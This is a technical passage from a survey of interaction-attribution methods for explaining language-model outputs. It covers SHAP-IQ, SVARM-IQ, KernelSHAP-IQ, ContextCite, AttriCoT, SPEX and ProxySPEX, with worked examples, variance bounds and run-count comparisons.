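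After extracting the span pairs, CLUE uses GPT-4o to label the spans in each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. It then puts the three highest-scoring pairs into a prompt for the original model to explain its uncertainty. A second version also steers the model's attention towards those spans while it writes, by sharply reducing the weight of all other tokens in 100 heads. To choose the heads, the researchers switched off each one in turn on 300 examples and measured how much the model's uncertainty changed. This tests a head's importance more directly than either method in SpanEx.

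With a 14-billion-parameter model, extracting and labelling the spans took about 2 of the 17 seconds spent on each example. Writing the explanation took most of the time.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers inserted random words and checked whether the explanations were more likely to mention the words that changed the model's uncertainty most. Across three models and two datasets, the correlation between a word's effect on uncertainty and its likelihood of being mentioned ranged from −0.13 to −0.03 without span pairs in the prompt, from 0.005 to 0.089 with them, and from 0.020 to 0.102 with both span pairs and steering. The improvement was consistent, but even the best correlation is weak. The explanations also mentioned at most 44% of the span pairs supplied.

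Twelve people ranked explanations for 40 claims. Each claim had three explanations, one from each of the two versions of CLUE and one generated without span pairs. A CLUE explanation came first for overall quality 68% of the time, which is about chance, since two of the three explanations came from CLUE. CLUE did somewhat better than chance on helpfulness, at 73%, and on avoiding redundancy, at 76%.

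Incomplete spans also caused errors in later steps. GPT-4o mislabelled 21 of the 150 pairs that the researchers checked by hand. In 12 of the 21, it labelled two agreeing spans as unrelated, typically because one was a fragment such as "D". The written explanations repeated 13 of the 21 mislabelled pairs.

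## Estimating interactions from randomly sampled masks

A graph of token pairs cannot represent an interaction among three tokens. Shapley and Banzhaf interactions are defined for groups of any size, but they are averages that take $2^n$ runs of the model to compute exactly for $n$ tokens. A random sample of masks can estimate them with a fraction of the runs. Quadrupling the sample halves the typical error, so the number of runs needed depends on the initial error and on how many interactions each run helps to estimate.

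### Revealing the units in random order

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values by revealing the units one at a time in randomly chosen orders, rather than in every possible order. Each order takes $n+1$ runs and gives an estimate for every unit.

An order is much less informative for Shapley interactions, because it only helps with a pair if the two units appear one right after the other. The units already visible then serve as the background, and four scores determine the pair's interaction against that background. Three come from the ordinary sequence, and the fourth requires an extra run that shows the second unit without the first.

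In a random order of 20 tokens, 19 of the 190 pairs are adjacent, so each pair is measured in only one order in ten on average. Each order takes 38 runs, not counting the two that show all the tokens or none. An average of one measurement per pair therefore takes about 380 runs, more than the 211 needed to measure every pair in the full text. Each triple is measured in only about one order in 63.

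The Shapley-Taylor index doesn't require a group's units to be adjacent in the sampled ordering. Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *SVARM-IQ*, note that each ordering can therefore update every group of the largest size, $k$, but each group needs its own discrete derivative, which multiplies the work by $2^k$.

### Using every run for every group

*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the formula so that each run can be used to estimate every interaction. The usual definition adds up discrete derivatives, each of which combines $2^k$ scores. *SHAP-IQ* rewrites this as a single sum over masks, in which each score appears once. A score's weight depends only on how many units the mask keeps and how many of those belong to the group. Every group therefore uses the same scores with different weights, which researchers call maximum sample reuse.

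Thies and colleagues write the estimator, in slightly different notation, as

$$\hat I(S)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v(T_i)\,\frac{(-1)^{k-|S\cap T_i|}\;p(|T_i\setminus S|)}{P(T_i)}.$$

Here $T_i$ is the set of visible units in run $i$, and $P(T_i)$ is the probability of drawing that mask. The function $p(t)$ gives the usual Shapley or Banzhaf weight for a background of $t$ units. Dividing by $P(T_i)$ corrects for sampling some masks more often than others.

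In a small example, masks can hide only "never", "fails" and "impress" in "Her acting never fails to impress". The sampling first picks how many of these three words to show, with equal chances for 0, 1, 2 and 3, and then picks a set of that size. The scores are invented, and the four for masks that leave "impress" visible are the same as before.

| Visible | Probability | Score | Multiplier for "never" and "fails" | Contribution |
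|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "never" | 1/12 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| "fails" | 1/12 | −1 | −6 | 6 |
| "impress" | 1/12 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| "never", "fails" | 1/12 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| "never", "impress" | 1/12 | −1 | −6 | 6 |
| "fails", "impress" | 1/12 | −2 | −6 | 12 |
| all three | 1/4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The contributions, weighted by their probabilities, average 4.5. This is the exact answer, because it is the average of the interaction between "never" and "fails" with "impress" hidden, which is 1, and with "impress" visible, which is 8.

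The run that shows only "fails" and "impress" contributes 12 to this estimate. It also contributes 12 to the estimate for "never" and "impress", and −12 to the estimate for "fails" and "impress". The true value for each of those pairs is 0.5, so a single contribution can be far from the true value even though the average is right. For "never" and "fails", the standard deviation of one contribution is 4.3, so the typical error after 100 runs is about 0.43.

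The number of runs needed depends on the size of the scores. Adding 10 to all eight scores changes no interaction, but it raises the standard deviation to 44, so the same accuracy would take about 100 times as many runs. SHAP-IQ reduces this problem by subtracting the score with everything hidden. It also runs all the masks of the smallest and largest sizes if the budget is large enough that random sampling would be expected to draw each of them at least once. It then samples only the sizes in between.

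Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on a sentiment classifier with 50 film reviews of 14 tokens each, short enough to compute exact values from all 16,384 masks. SHAP-IQ estimated Shapley and Shapley-Taylor interactions much more accurately than permutation sampling did. For Faith-Shap, a regression method did better on the reviews, but SHAP-IQ did better on artificial functions with 30 units and 50 random interactions. In one comparison, using only the smallest and largest masks, without random sampling, gave the most accurate results. Shapley weights are large for nearly complete and nearly empty texts, which helps explain this result.

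### How the error grows with length and order

Thies and colleagues prove a bound on the variance of this estimator when the sampling gives every mask size an equal chance. For Shapley interactions of order $k\ge2$,

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat I(S)\big]\le C_k\,\frac{\|v\|_\infty^2\;n^{k-1}}{m},$$

where $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute score over all masks and $C_k$ depends only on the order. For single units, $\log n$ replaces $n^{k-1}$. With 100 units and triples, $n^{k-1}$ is 10,000, so the number of runs must far exceed 10,000 before the bound guarantees a small error.

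The proof also gives the exact factor that multiplies $\|v\|_\infty^2/m$. The table lists this factor for 100 units and the number of runs needed to reduce the standard deviation to a tenth of the largest score.

| Order | Groups | Exact factor | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.5 | 1,050 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 223 | 22,300 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 5,770 | 577,000 |

At a tenth of a second each, the runs in the last row take 16 hours. These figures are for the worst case, where the scores for all masks are about as large as the largest one. An error of a tenth of the largest score may be too much, since many interactions are smaller than that.

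Most of the growth comes from a few rare masks. For a given triple, the mask that hides exactly those three units has a Shapley weight of 1/98, but the sampling draws it only once in 16.3 million runs. The estimator compensates by multiplying that mask's score by about 167,000. This mask and the one that shows only the three units account for 59% of the exact factor. A sample of a few thousand runs will almost certainly contain neither, so repeated estimates can agree and still be wrong.

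Sampling masks in proportion to one group's weights avoids the problem. Thies and colleagues show that the variance is then at most $4^k\|v\|_\infty^2/m$, however long the text is. For a triple, 6,400 runs are enough to reach the accuracy in the table. Those runs suit only that triple, though, so the growth with $n$ comes from using one sample for every group. Going by these bounds, separate sampling takes fewer total runs than a shared sample only for a shortlist of up to about 90 triples.

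Banzhaf interactions avoid this trade-off because they weight all backgrounds equally. Masks drawn by flipping a coin for each unit therefore match the weights for every group at once, and the $4^k$ bound holds for all groups with a single set of sampled masks. This saves a great many runs if the researcher can accept averages dominated by half-hidden text.

Thies and colleagues use the estimator to correct the errors of a fitted proxy model. They recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 units, or when the number of runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. On medium-sized inputs, the correction helped only with more than 10,000 runs.

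### Sorting the masks before averaging

SVARM-IQ, from Kolpaczki and colleagues, reduces the error by stratified sampling, which divides a population into similar groups and averages each one separately. For the pair "never" and "fails", it groups the masks by which of the two words are visible and how many other units are. It takes the plain average of the scores in each group, then combines these averages with the usual signs and weights. Every mask belongs to exactly one group for each pair, so each run still contributes to the estimate for every pair.

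This removes the large multipliers. Once every class contains at least one run, adding 10 to all the scores doesn't change the estimate, because the signs cancel it. The remaining error depends on how much scores vary within a class, which is usually less than they vary overall.

The number of averages to store is

$$2^k\,(n-k+1)\binom{n}{k},$$

which comes to 14,440 for the pairs in a 20-token text, 164,160 for the triples and 7.9 million for groups of five. Kolpaczki and colleagues acknowledge that this makes high orders impractical.

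The estimates are provably correct on average, and their variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of sampled runs. Both guarantees require a warm-up that gives each class a run of its own. For pairs among 100 units, the warm-up alone would take 1.9 million runs. The practical version skips the warm-up and counts a class with no sampled runs as zero, so the proof doesn't cover this version and its accuracy has to be judged from experiments.

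In those experiments, on the same kind of 14-token reviews and on images cut into 16 patches, SVARM-IQ estimated pair and triple interactions more accurately than SHAP-IQ or permutation sampling. It was also better at identifying the ten strongest interactions, and it led even with few runs. For one photograph of two Labradors, its estimates of the pair interactions after 5,000 runs were hard to tell from the exact values, which took 65,536 runs. Patches showing complementary parts of a face, such as eyes and a mouth, reinforced each other, while two patches that both showed eyes were partly redundant. For Faith-Shap, regression was again more accurate.

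The researchers needed exact values to compare against, so all these inputs were short enough for exact computation. With 16 patches there are only 120 pairs. The results are weak evidence about documents with hundreds of units, where many more classes would have few runs or none.

### Fitting a formula to the runs

Regression treats each masked run as a data point and looks for a formula that predicts the score from the mask. The simplest formula gives each unit one weight and has no interaction terms:

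$$\hat v(S)=b+\sum_{i\in S}w_i.$$

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses random masks to find which sentences in a supplied context led a language model to make a particular statement. It draws masks uniformly from all possible ones, deletes the sentences each mask hides and computes the probability $p$ of the original statement. It then converts $p$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a formula that adds up weights could otherwise predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.

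In one example, the model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 masked runs were enough. Ordinary least squares can't determine 98 weights from 32 scores. ContextCite uses LASSO, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty,

$$\lambda\sum_i|w_i|,$$

and so sets most weights to exactly zero. This works if only a few sentences matter. In news summaries and question answering, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that few sentences changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more when removed, even when the context was long. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same fit to tokens, with $\lambda=0.01$.

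In the Antarctica example, two sentences mattered, and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of removing each. But the formula has no term for interactions between units. For the original scores of "never" and "fails" (3 with both visible, −1 with only "never", −2 with only "fails" and 2 with neither), the best linear fit gives "never" a weight of 1 and "fails" a weight of 0, so the explanation would list "fails" as irrelevant. This fit accounts for only 6% of the variation in the score, and the interaction accounts for the other 94%.

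Liu and colleagues compared ContextCite with their own shortcuts, and no baseline was both faster and more accurate than the shortcuts. But they measured accuracy by the effect of removing one piece from an otherwise complete text, whereas ContextCite averages over contexts with about half the sentences missing.

### Adding interaction terms

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, fits the same kind of linear formula but weights the masks as Faith-Shap does, so that the results are Shapley values. KernelSHAP-IQ, from Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, extends this to Shapley interactions. It first fits the single units, and then fits pairs to what the single units failed to predict. If scores are measured from the score with everything hidden, the improved prediction is

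$$\hat v_2(T)=\sum_{i\in T}\phi_i-\frac12\sum_{|\{i,j\}\cap T|=1}I(\{i,j\}),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of unit $i$. The second sum covers the pairs that the mask splits, showing one unit and hiding the other.

In the two-word example, the Shapley values are 1 for "never" and 0 for "fails", and the interaction is 8. With only "never" visible, the formula predicts 1 − 4 = −3, which matches the fall from 2 to −1. With only "fails" visible, it predicts 0 − 4 = −4, which matches the fall from 2 to −2.

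Fumagalli and colleagues prove that KernelSHAP-IQ, a weighted fit of this kind, gives the correct Shapley interactions for pairs. For higher orders, they offer a conjecture that agrees with their numerical checks. They report more accurate estimates than earlier sampling methods across several datasets and kinds of model. Thies and colleagues describe KernelSHAP-IQ as the most accurate earlier method when many model runs are available, but say it needs impractically many runs to fit a large number of interactions.

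*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds interaction terms to the regression for a different purpose, to get better Shapley values for single units. Each term has a coefficient that applies only when all its units are visible. After the fit, the method divides each coefficient equally among the units in that term. For "never" and "fails", the coefficients are −3 and −4 for the single words and 8 for the pair. Splitting the 8 equally gives −3 + 4 = 1 for "never" and −4 + 4 = 0 for "fails", which are the correct Shapley values.

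Many implementations of KernelSHAP get the benefit of the pair terms with less computation by drawing masks in opposite pairs, so that each mask hides exactly what the other leaves visible. This provably gives the same Shapley values as fitting every pair interaction, provided there are enough runs to do that fit. Judging by the formula above, this works because a mask and its opposite split the same pairs, so the interaction terms cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. In the example, the score with only "never" visible minus the score with only "fails" visible is 1, the difference between their Shapley values. This sampling improves the scores for single units but doesn't estimate any interaction.

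The PolySHAP tests covered 15 prediction tasks with 8 to 101 units, using up to 20,000 runs. With ordinary sampling, adding pair terms made the Shapley value estimates more accurate, and adding triples improved them further. Adding even a random-looking half of the possible terms helped. With opposite masks, only the triples improved accuracy. The gains were smaller on tasks with 60 or more units, where the budget allowed only a small share of the triples. Only one task used text, and its reviews were 14 tokens long.

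### Too many terms to fit

An ordinary regression needs more runs than it has terms, and the number of terms grows in the same way as the number of scattered groups.

| Units | Single units only | Up to pairs | Up to triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,350 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 |

For 100 units, a regression up to pairs therefore takes at least 5,051 runs. Hiding each unit and each pair in turn, plus one run on the full text, takes the same number, so regression doesn't save any runs. It estimates interactions averaged over many backgrounds instead of interactions in the full text. With only 5,051 runs, these estimates may be poor, because the fit treats any higher-order interactions as pair effects.

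The calculation after the runs becomes expensive too. With $d'$ terms, solving the regression takes time in proportion to

$$m\,d'^2+d'^3.$$

Doubling the text from 100 to 200 units multiplies the number of regression terms, up to triples, by 8. The number of runs must grow by at least as much, so solving the regression takes about 512 times as long. For the largest PolySHAP task, with 101 units, a full fit up to triples would have needed 171,801 terms, more than eight times the maximum number of runs.

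SHAP-IQ avoids solving a large regression, and a researcher can limit it to chosen groups. Without that limit, each run updates the estimate for every group, so estimating all 161,700 triples from 577,000 runs would take 93 billion updates. LASSO can fit more terms than there are runs, as ContextCite does for single sentences, but a standard implementation still needs a column of data for every term.

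### Changing the words around one phrase

The methods so far mostly use masks that hide much of the text, which can leave the model reading fragments. Sampling and Occlusion, from Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, keeps the text readable by varying the words around a phrase. To score "never fails", it replaces nearby words with alternatives drawn from a language model, which might give "The cast never fails to charm". It then hides "never fails" and measures the change in the score. The final score is the average change over many such contexts:

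$$\phi(p)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big[s(x^{(r)})-s(x^{(r)}\setminus p)\big],$$

where $x^{(r)}$ is the text with its $r$-th set of replacement words, $x^{(r)}\setminus p$ is the same text with the phrase $p$ hidden, and $s$ is the model's score.

Each context takes two runs, however long the phrase is. With 20 contexts per phrase, scoring the 90 spans of up to five tokens in a 20-token text takes 3,600 runs. The score of a phrase doesn't have to equal the sum of its words' scores, so "never fails" can get a positive score even if "fails" gets a negative one.

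Jin and colleagues tested the method on BERT and on LSTMs, an older type of language model. It scored words and phrases better than earlier methods, according to both human judges and automatic measures.

The averaging removes the influence of neighbouring words by design, which is useful for learning what a phrase usually contributes but less so for explaining one sentence. If the original review contains "never fails to impress", a context such as "never fails to disappoint" would still pull the average down. The method also tests only phrases chosen in advance, so it doesn't search for distant words that interact.

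### Hiding one or two units at a time

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter et al., 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method for showing which steps in a model's written reasoning led to later steps. AttriCoT splits the question, reasoning and answer into units and removes one unit at a time, which keeps the text close to the original. After each removal, it computes the log-probability of every later unit. Each run therefore measures one unit's effect on everything that follows, and the number of runs equals the number of units.

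AttriCoT removes one unit at a time and fits a linear formula to the results. These runs give exactly enough data to determine each weight, so without the optional LASSO penalty, the fit reproduces ordinary occlusion. A second version, AttriCoT-2x, doubles the number of runs by also removing randomly chosen pairs of units.

To test the scores, Wei and colleagues removed the highest-ranked units first, up to 20% of those before a given step, and measured how far the step's log-probability fell. They used four reasoning models and five datasets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the basic version beat the other methods that use a similar number of runs. Its closest competitor, Thought Anchors, also removes one sentence at a time but measures the change in the model's whole range of predictions for the next token.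 The test somewhat favours AttriCoT, because AttriCoT's scores are based on the same log-probability that the test measures.

AttriCoT-2x, which doubles the runs, did better than the basic version in 18 of the 20 combinations, but never by more than about 1%. This small gain doesn't mean that the reasoning steps rarely interact, because the linear formula has no interaction terms. It can only spread a pair's joint effect over the scores of single units, and the test checks only how those units rank.

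The extra runs contain more information than the formula uses. Each run that removes two units, combined with the full-text run and the runs that remove each unit alone, gives the four scores needed to compute that pair's interaction in the full text. For a reasoning trace of 100 units, the runs in AttriCoT-2x are enough to compute about 100 pair interactions. Choosing pairs at random would cover only 2% of the 4,950 pairs, so it would be a poor way to find the strongest interactions, but it could show how common strong ones are.

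## Recovering a few strong interactions from coded masks

SPEX (Spectral Explainer; Kang et al., ICML 2025) finds strong interactions without listing every candidate group, whereas regression needs a term for each one. It chooses masks so that the pattern of scores identifies the tokens in each interaction. The technique comes from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message from a garbled signal.

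### The Fourier transform of a value function

SPEX measures interactions with Fourier coefficients. In the notation of Butler and colleagues, where $S$ is the set of visible units, the coefficient of a group $T$ is

$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S).$$

A score counts as positive if the mask leaves an even number of the group's units visible, and as negative if it leaves an odd number. Adding up the coefficients with the same signs gives back the scores:

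$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T).$$

In an invented example with the words "never" and "fails", the score is 2 when neither word is visible, −1 when only "never" is visible, −2 when only "fails" is visible, and 3 when both are visible. These scores give four coefficients.

| Group | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| no words | (2 − 1 − 2 + 3)/4 | 0.5 |
| "never" | (2 + 1 − 2 − 3)/4 | −0.5 |
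| "fails" | (2 − 1 + 2 − 3)/4 | 0 |
| "never" and "fails" | (2 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 | 2 |

With only "never" visible, the second formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 − 2 = −1, as it should.

The coefficient for no words is the average score. Multiplying the coefficient for any other group $T$ by $(-2)^{|T|}$ gives that group's Banzhaf interaction, which here is 1 for "never", 0 for "fails" and 8 for the pair. Like Banzhaf interactions, Fourier coefficients therefore mostly describe text with about half its words hidden when the input is long.

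Leaving out the average, the squared coefficients add up to the variance of the scores, which is 0.25 + 0 + 4 = 4.25 in the example. The pair accounts for 4/4.25, or 94%, of this variance, which is the share that the linear fit missed. If an explanation keeps some exact coefficients and drops the rest, its faithfulness R² is the share of the variance that the kept coefficients account for.

### Few coefficients, few units

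A 100-unit text has $2^{100}$ coefficients. SPEX can find the important ones only if few coefficients are far from zero (sparsity) and those few involve small groups of units (low degree).

Researchers can check both assumptions on short inputs. In *Learning to Understand* (2024), Kang, Erginbas and colleagues computed every Möbius coefficient for three models with about 20 input units each. A few thousand of the roughly one million coefficients reproduced nearly all the variation in the scores, and coefficients for small groups of units accounted for most of it. Qin and colleagues found similar sparsity with AND and OR interactions.

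But a model with few nonzero Möbius coefficients can have many more nonzero Fourier coefficients. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, point out that an effect requiring $d$ units to be visible together has $2^d$ nonzero Fourier coefficients. For example, if five words add 32 points only when all five are visible, the effect has one Möbius coefficient of 32, but 32 Fourier coefficients of 1 or −1.

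### Sorting the coefficients into bins

Suppose the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" has only three nonzero coefficients: 3 for the pair "never" and "fails", −2 for "impress" alone, and 1 for the pair "acting" and "impress". These values are invented for this example, and the researcher doesn't know them in advance.

SPEX starts by drawing $b$ random sets of units. With $b=2$, the sets might be {"Her", "never", "impress"} and {"acting", "to"}. Combining the sets in every possible way gives $2^b=4$ masks, which show nothing, the first set, the second set, or both. If two sets overlap, the combined mask hides the units they share. The model's scores on these masks are 2, −2, 0 and 0.

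Applying the Fourier transform to just these four scores gives four sums, or bins. Each bin adds up the coefficients of many groups. A group's bin depends on whether it shares an odd or even number of units with each random set.

| Units shared with the first set | Units shared with the second set | Sum | Nonzero coefficients in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 | none |
| odd | even | 1 | 3 for "never" and "fails"; −2 for "impress" |
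| even | odd | 0 | none |
| odd | odd | 1 | 1 for "acting" and "impress" |

Two bins have a sum of 1, but only one of them contains a single coefficient. To tell them apart, SPEX repeats the four runs with some units switched, so that every mask that showed those units now hides them and vice versa. This reverses the sign of each coefficient whose group contains an odd number of the switched units.

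In the last bin, switching either "acting" or "impress" changes the sum from 1 to −1, and switching any other word leaves it at 1. The constant size indicates a single coefficient, and the sign changes identify "acting" and "impress" as its two members. In the mixed bin, switching "never" or "fails" gives −5 and switching "impress" gives 5. Because the size changes, the bin must contain more than one coefficient.

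A second round with different random sets can separate them. The sets {"acting", "never"} and {"fails", "impress"} leave "impress" alone in a bin with a sum of −2. Subtracting −2 from the first round's mixed bin leaves 1 − (−2) = 3. After the same correction to the switched versions, only "never" and "fails" reverse the sign, so the remaining coefficient, 3, belongs to that pair. SPEX repeats this process, called message passing, until it finds no more coefficients.

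In this example, two rounds of four masks, each in seven versions, take up to 56 runs, only slightly fewer than the 64 needed to test every possible mask of the sentence. The method saves more on longer texts, where each mask needs far fewer versions than the text has units.

### Identifying the members with a code

If a group has only one member, a researcher can find it among 100 units with seven switches. The researcher numbers the units in binary, then switches all the units whose last digit is 1, then all those whose second-to-last digit is 1, and so on. The sign changes only when the member's digit in that position is 1, so the seven results give the member's number.

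This simple scheme is ambiguous for groups with several members, because different groups can produce the same signs. SPEX instead takes its switching sets from a BCH code, an error-correcting code. With about $t\log_2 n$ sets, every group of up to $t$ units produces a different pattern of signs. An established decoding algorithm recovers the members from the pattern without searching through the groups.

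On a real model, a bin with one strong coefficient also contains a great many weak ones, which can make some of the signs wrong. The code can correct these errors only if the number of wrong signs plus the number of members is at most $t$. Kang and colleagues set $t=5$, which guarantees that the code can recover a pair despite up to three wrong signs, but a group of five only if every sign is correct. In practice, SPEX does somewhat better by treating signs as doubtful when the sum is close to zero and trying the most likely corrections.

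Before accepting a decoded group, SPEX checks that the group belongs in that bin and that its signs closely match the measured sums. It estimates the group's coefficient by correcting the signs of the sums from all the switched versions and averaging them, which reduces the influence of the weak coefficients.

### The number of runs

Each round has $2^b$ masks in about $t\log_2 n$ versions. For $C$ rounds, the total is therefore about

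$$C\cdot 2^b\cdot t\cdot\log_2 n.$$

Kang and colleagues use $C=3$, $b=8$ and $t=5$. For 100 units, the formula gives about 25,500 runs, compared with 75,287,520 groups of exactly five units.

The actual number of runs is 31,488, because BCH codes come in fixed lengths of $2^m-1$, and the length must cover both the units and the switching sets. One hundred units and 35 sets don't fit in a length of 127, so SPEX uses 255, which requires 40 sets. With the unswitched version, that makes 3 × 256 × 41 runs. At a tenth of a second each, they take 52 minutes one after another, but they can run in parallel because SPEX fixes all the masks in advance.

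The length of the text has little effect on the number of runs SPEX needs, which rises only to 43,008 when the text grows from 100 to 1,000 units. Hiding each unit and each pair in turn takes 5,051 runs for 100 units and 500,501 for 1,000. SPEX therefore needs more runs than this method up to 265 units and fewer beyond that. However, the two methods measure different things. SPEX looks for groups of up to five units and averages over many backgrounds, while hiding every pair measures only pair interactions in the full text.

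### Results on reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, and on two sets of questions, HotpotQA and DROP, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. DROP's questions require counting, adding or sorting facts from a paragraph.

The single-unit baselines were LIME, SHAP and Banzhaf values. The interaction baselines were Faith-Shap, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Banzhaf, which fits a list of interactions as Faith-Shap does but weights all masks equally. The table gives the average faithfulness R² for selected lengths. The last column shows Faith-Banzhaf at the highest practical order, which was always the best interaction baseline.

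| Text | Units | SPEX | Best single-unit method | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | too slow |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | too slow |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
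| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |

SPEX beat the single-unit methods at every length, though its lead was only 0.04 on DROP paragraphs of 256 to 511 words. It was about as accurate as Faith-Banzhaf where Faith-Banzhaf could run, so its main advantage is that it works on texts too long for the enumerating methods. Its perfect score of 1.00 on reviews of 8 to 15 words means little, because up to 14 words its nominal budget exceeds the number of possible masks.

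For the longest reviews, SPEX found an average of only 82 coefficients, so most of the words don't appear in the explanation. Predicting 71% of the variation with so few coefficients is impressive. The other 29% could come from many weak interactions or from some strong ones that SPEX missed, and we can't tell which from R².

The removal test used each method's formula to predict which units to hide for the largest change in score, then measured the actual change. On texts of 32 to 63 units, SPEX did about as well on reviews as methods that list all pairs, and better than them on DROP and HotpotQA. On longer texts, it beat the single-unit methods.

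HotpotQA also marks the sentences that people consider necessary for each answer. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and calculated the share of sentences in them that were marked. SPEX did better than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at every budget. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences, out of 341,376 possible triples.

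That example is more informative than the average, because the measure gives a perfect score to an "interaction" that consists of one marked sentence. A method could therefore score well without finding which sentences work together. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) raises the related objection that the annotations are a flat set and may not be comparable with interactions. It also notes that the tests cover only a handful of datasets.

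A small follow-up experiment tested an explanation by changing the prompt. The same Llama model answered the altered trolley problem correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX found that many words in the final sentence, which mentions that the reader hasn't stretched yet, pushed the model towards the wrong answer, as did the combination "you haven't yet". Deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%, even though it gives a reason for the correct answer, but the model still answered incorrectly most of the time.

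### Why Möbius coefficients failed under noise

The 2024 method from Kang and colleagues already used bins and repeated subtraction, but with Möbius coefficients. It identified the members of a group by group testing, a technique proposed in 1943 to test soldiers for syphilis by pooling their blood samples. In simulations with 1,000 units and 100 nonzero coefficients, it recovered every coefficient exactly from a tiny fraction of the possible masks.

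It did much worse in practice, which Kang and colleagues attribute to noise. Even when a model always gives the same score for the same mask, its many weak interactions act as noise in the search for strong ones.

With $b=8$, a Fourier bin averages 256 scores, some with their signs flipped, so independent errors of similar size shrink to 1/16 of the error in one score. The largest Möbius bin adds and subtracts all 256 scores without dividing, so its error is 16 times that of one score, as for any interaction of order eight, and 256 times that of the Fourier bin.

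The 2024 paper includes a noise-tolerant version with a mathematical guarantee. But its proof assumes errors of equal size in the bins rather than in the scores, so it doesn't account for this amplification.

Using Fourier coefficients for the search doesn't prevent anyone from reporting Möbius coefficients afterwards. The conversion is

$$m(T)=(-2)^{|T|}\sum_{R\supseteq T}F(R),$$

which gives −2 × (−0.5 + 2) = −3 for "never", as before.

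Erginbas and colleagues return to Möbius coefficients and search for them by choosing each mask based on earlier results. Hiding half of the units lowers the score by the sum of the coefficients of all groups that include a hidden unit. If the sum is zero, the search discards those groups; otherwise it divides them further. For $s$ nonzero coefficients on groups of up to $d$ units, the number of runs grows as $s\,d\log(n/d)$, which is close to the theoretical minimum. If there are 100 units in total and 100 nonzero coefficients on groups of up to five, the search takes on the order of 2,000 runs.

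However, the search requires exact scores and coefficients that never cancel. Making it tolerate noise is an open problem. In the original two-word example, the coefficients that involve "never" or "fails" are −3, −4 and 8, which add to 1. A search that filtered out sums of 1 as noise would miss the interaction of 8. Erginbas and colleagues tested the method on networks of logic gates and chemical reactions, not on language models.

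### Too many coefficients or too few runs

SPEX has no mathematical guarantee either, and Kang and colleagues say it can fail if the interactions aren't sparse. As a rough illustration, suppose 100 equally strong coefficients fall at random into 256 bins. Each has a 68% chance of being alone in its bin in any one round, and a 97% chance of being alone in at least one of three rounds. With 1,000 coefficients, those chances fall to 2% and 6%, so SPEX has very few to identify and subtract.

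Reducing the budget causes the same crowding. With $b=4$, a 100-unit text takes 1,968 runs, but each round has only 16 bins. One of 100 equally strong coefficients has about a 0.5% chance of being alone in a bin in any round. SPEX can still find a coefficient that is much larger than everything else in its bin, so small budgets work best when a few interactions dominate.

Published results conflict on how well SPEX works with few runs. Kang and colleagues report that it often beat single-unit and pairwise methods even with $b=4$. Butler and colleagues compared it with LASSO on single units, using between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ runs, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 units. SPEX matched LASSO's faithfulness only near the top of that range. In removal tests with $8n\log_2 n$ runs, it beat LASSO on film reviews but not on HotpotQA, DROP or captioned images.

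With a budget of a few thousand runs, a formula that ignores interactions can therefore predict the model's output better than SPEX does. ProxySPEX, its successor by Butler and colleagues, matches the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs.

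## Fitting decision trees to the masked runs

SPEX needs specially designed masks to decode the scores. ProxySPEX (Butler et al., NeurIPS 2025) uses ordinary random masks instead. It trains decision trees to predict the model's score from the mask, then calculates the interactions from the trees. The trees act as a proxy for the model, and evaluating them on another mask takes almost no compute. ProxySPEX needs fewer model runs than SPEX because it relies on another regularity in how models respond to masks.

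### Strong interactions usually come with their subsets

The regularity is hierarchy. If the Fourier coefficient of a group of three units is large, the coefficients of some of the pairs and single units inside that group are usually large too. Butler and colleagues measure this with the direct subset rate. They take the set $\mathcal F_k$ of the $k$ groups with the largest coefficients, remove one unit at a time from each group, and check how many of the resulting smaller groups are also in $\mathcal F_k$:

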